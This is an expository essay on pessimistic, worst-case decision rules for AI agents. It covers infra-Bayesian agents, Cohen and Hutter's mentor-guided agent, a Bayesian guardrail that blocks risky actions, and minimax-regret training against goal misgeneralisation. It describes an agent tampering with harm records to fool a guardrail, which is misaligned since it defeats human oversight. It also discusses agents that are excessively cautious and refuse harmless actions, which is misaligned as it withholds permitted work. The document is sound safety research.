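Buchak's defence of caution has its own critics. Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles without knowing what position they would have in it, and asked how they would fare in the worst one. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that Buchak's alternative relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption that these people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Her defence therefore starts from probabilities that Rawls refused to use.

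Legal scholars and philosophers have had the same argument about public policy. Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four conditions that make it attractive. The first is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating them. Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, defends an uncertainty-averse approach for cases such as climate change and new pandemics, where policymakers may have no reasoned basis for assigning probabilities. In both positions, the case for caution depends on what the policymaker knows, and an agent's hypothesis set should likewise depend on what the agent knows.

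### Assuming the worst about what nobody can see

Evidence can rule out hypotheses only about things the agent can observe. David Matolcsi argued that pessimism about everything it can't observe could give an agent strange values.

He assumes that each additional exact copy of someone's suffering adds less harm than the one before. Suppose k copies do 1,000 × √k units of harm, and a child's ice cream is worth 1 unit of good. An agent can provide the ice cream only by creating a person and torturing them. If no copies of this suffering exist yet, the torture adds 1,000 units of harm and the agent refuses. But a pessimistic agent might assume that parts of the universe it can't observe already contain a trillion copies. One more then adds only about 0.0005 units, so the agent accepts. It doesn't assume that unseen copies of the ice cream exist, because those would be good. In the limit, the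 agent acts as if nothing that happens has negative value, a result Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem, but she argues that it arises only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. They do in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of her theory in which agents reason about which computations the universe is running. She made that assumption because it gives the hypotheses convenient mathematical properties, which she suspects are important for learning but hasn't shown to be necessary. She has also suggested that such an agent might create little suffering in practice, since it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly rejects that defence. Neither of them wants to build a powerful AI on these assumptions as they stand.

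The weighted hypotheses from the previous section could also prevent this result. If the agent gives 95% of its weight to a hypothesis with no hidden copies and 5% to one in which anything could be hidden, the torture counts as a loss of about 950 and the agent refuses. Another solution Matolcsi mentions is to count every copy in full, but infra-Bayesian physicalism relies on not doing so.

A commenter on Matolcsi's argument pointed out that assuming the worst can also mislead an agent when things are already very bad. Someone who gets every question wrong on a test with five choices per question would average 20% by guessing at random, so random interference with their answers would help. An agent that treats every unknown influence as harmful would try to prevent that interference.

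### Four ways to set the width

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.5 or use a machine that pays 1 with unknown probability p. The machine has paid out 60 times in 100 tries. Even if the agent always uses maximin, its choice depends on how the designer constructs the set of hypotheses about p.

| Method | Values of p in the set | Machine's worst-case score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.46 | Sure 0.5 |
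| Posterior cut-off at 99% | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.55 | Machine |
| Posterior cut-off at 99.5% | 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.45 | Sure 0.5 |
| Expert bounds | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | Sure 0.5 |
| Expert bounds narrowed with a Hurwicz weight of t = 0.7 | 0.52 to 0.8 | 0.52 | Machine |

The confidence interval here uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) after n independent tries, where δ is the permitted probability of error. After 10,000 tries with the same success rate, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.59 and the agent would switch to the machine. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, the interval contains the true p with probability at least 95%. Whenever it does, the machine is worth at least its worst-case score; otherwise, the score may be too high. If p drifts, the interval could miss the true p much more than 5% of the time.

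A confidence set shrinks only where the agent has data, and a pessimistic agent avoids whatever it hasn't tried. An agent that starts with no data would allow any p from 0 to 1, take the sure 0.5 and never learn more. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that standard robust planning methods assume the planner knows the approximate transition probabilities everywhere. To learn them by exploring, the planner would have to experience the failures it wants to avoid.

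With a posterior cut-off, the agent starts with a prior over hypotheses and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then adds hypotheses to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability passes the cut-off. In the table, the prior gives equal weight to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. After 60 successes, their posterior probabilities are about 0.9%, 50.3% and 48.8%, so a 99% cut-off narrowly excludes 0.45 and a 99.5% cut-off includes it. If the cut-off is high enough and the prior gave the true hypothesis some weight, that hypothesis probably stays in the set permanently. If the true p is 0.3, which isn't on the list, the posterior eventually concentrates on 0.45, and the agent overestimates p by half.

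A hypothesis just inside the cut-off has as much influence as the most probable one, while a hypothesis just outside has none. A designer could avoid this jump by gradually reducing the influence of hypotheses as they become less plausible, using either the penalties of variational preferences or the weights that Halpern and Leung put on regret.

Expert bounds stay fixed until someone revises them. They guarantee at least the worst-case score for every p within them, but provide no protection if p is outside. They also stop the agent from learning, so with a lower bound of 0.4, it will refuse the machine even after a million successes.

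The Hurwicz weight narrows the set for a different reason. Kosoy's construction averages every value of p with 0.8, the value most favourable to the machine, so it removes the low values without any evidence against them. The score of 0.52 is guaranteed only over the narrowed set. If p is 0.4, which the experts allowed, the machine is worth 0.4. It is safer to average with a best estimate, as Ellsberg's rule for his urn does. With an estimate of 0.6 and the same weight, the set runs from 0.46 to 0.74 whichever bet is being evaluated, and the agent takes the sure 0.5 over the machine.

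### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter use a posterior cut-off, β, and solve the exploration problem by giving the agent a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent has a prior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. At each step, the agent:

1. keeps the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β;
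2. finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models;
3. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world;
4. lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor if, for example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin and heads always gives twice the reward. The agent then eventually picks heads more than half the time.

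Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. For any such event, the agent's world-models include a "doomsday" model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can count against this model relative to the truth. As long as it stays in the agent's set, any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

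The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of the doomsday model. If w is one in 10,000, limiting this probability to 1% requires a β of 0.999999. The designer doesn't need to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it, but does need a β high enough for its w. An event that takes longer to describe would have a smaller w under a simplicity prior, so the agent would have to be more pessimistic to avoid it.

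The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of accident would also be reluctant to try a new cure unless the mentor tried it first. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter say that the set of all world-models a program can approximate would be large enough to make this assumption harmless, but they acknowledge that their agent is intractable unless the set is very simple. Kosoy's argument for partial descriptions is meant for agents that can't compute with such a large set.

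### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a prior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for the action. It keeps the plausible theories and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

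The rule for plausibility uses a number α between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory in the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. The four theories below illustrate the rule.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Predicted probability of harm |
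|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 1%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 20%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 90%. Averaging over the theories gives about 3%. If the guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 5%, it allows this one at α = 0.1 and blocks it at the two smaller values.

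Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk of any action. The data don't have to be independent. The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true theory being unlikely to fall far below its prior. The probability that it ever falls to a twentieth of its prior, for instance, is at most 5%.

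The test of the guardrail used ten simulated slot machines that explode, ending the episode, if they pay out too much. This setup imitates a conflict between what the user wants and what is safe. Each machine has ten known yes-or-no features, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about which features add to the reward. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds.

Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. To guarantee 95% reliability with equal prior weights, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

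High values of α also made the guardrail look safer than it was. Its estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. When the true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. The limit on acceptable risk also matters, because an agent that accepts a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of an explosion.

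A small α can help when the agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts harm, and another predicts only whether someone records harm. Their predictions match as long as harm is recorded accurately, so data from that period can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

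Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Excessive caution also hurt the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit when most worlds were safe. Bengio and colleagues also hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations. Like infra-Bayesian hypotheses, these are meant to remove the need for a prior that includes a correct model of everything.

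### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

Designers can also use a worst-case rule during training and leave it out of the finished agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

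Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and going to the corner earns 0.2 when the cheese is elsewhere. If only 1% of training mazes put the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages just 0.008 below the best possible return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes it meets later have the cheese elsewhere, its average shortfall rises to 0.72. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows failures of this kind whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the training error, which is 0.01 here.

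Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes on which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. It can keep moving the cheese to places the mouse doesn't go, until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Since the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze the adversary could have chosen, so its average regret is also at most 0.01 under any later mixture of those mazes.

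Maximin over returns doesn't give the same protection, because one hopeless maze can hide everything else.

| Maze | Return from going to the corner | Return from going to the cheese | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese almost unreachable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest return | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Largest regret | 0.8 | 0 | |

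Both policies have the same lowest return, so they tie under maximin. Regret is zero in the third maze because no policy could do better there. Regret still depends on the available options, but this causes less trouble than it did for planners, because the benchmark is the best possible policy in each maze, and a rival can't change that by adding an option.

In experiments with computer-generated grid worlds, training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that searched for levels with high regret were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they didn't always find a minimax regret policy. The theoretical guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the highest regret. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee must also allow for any unavoidable regret.

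The designer doesn't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the training environment must be able to produce levels that expose it, and the reward must be correct in those rare levels. For example, an adversary that can't move the cheese out of the corner can't produce a level in which a mouse that always goes to the corner misses the cheese.
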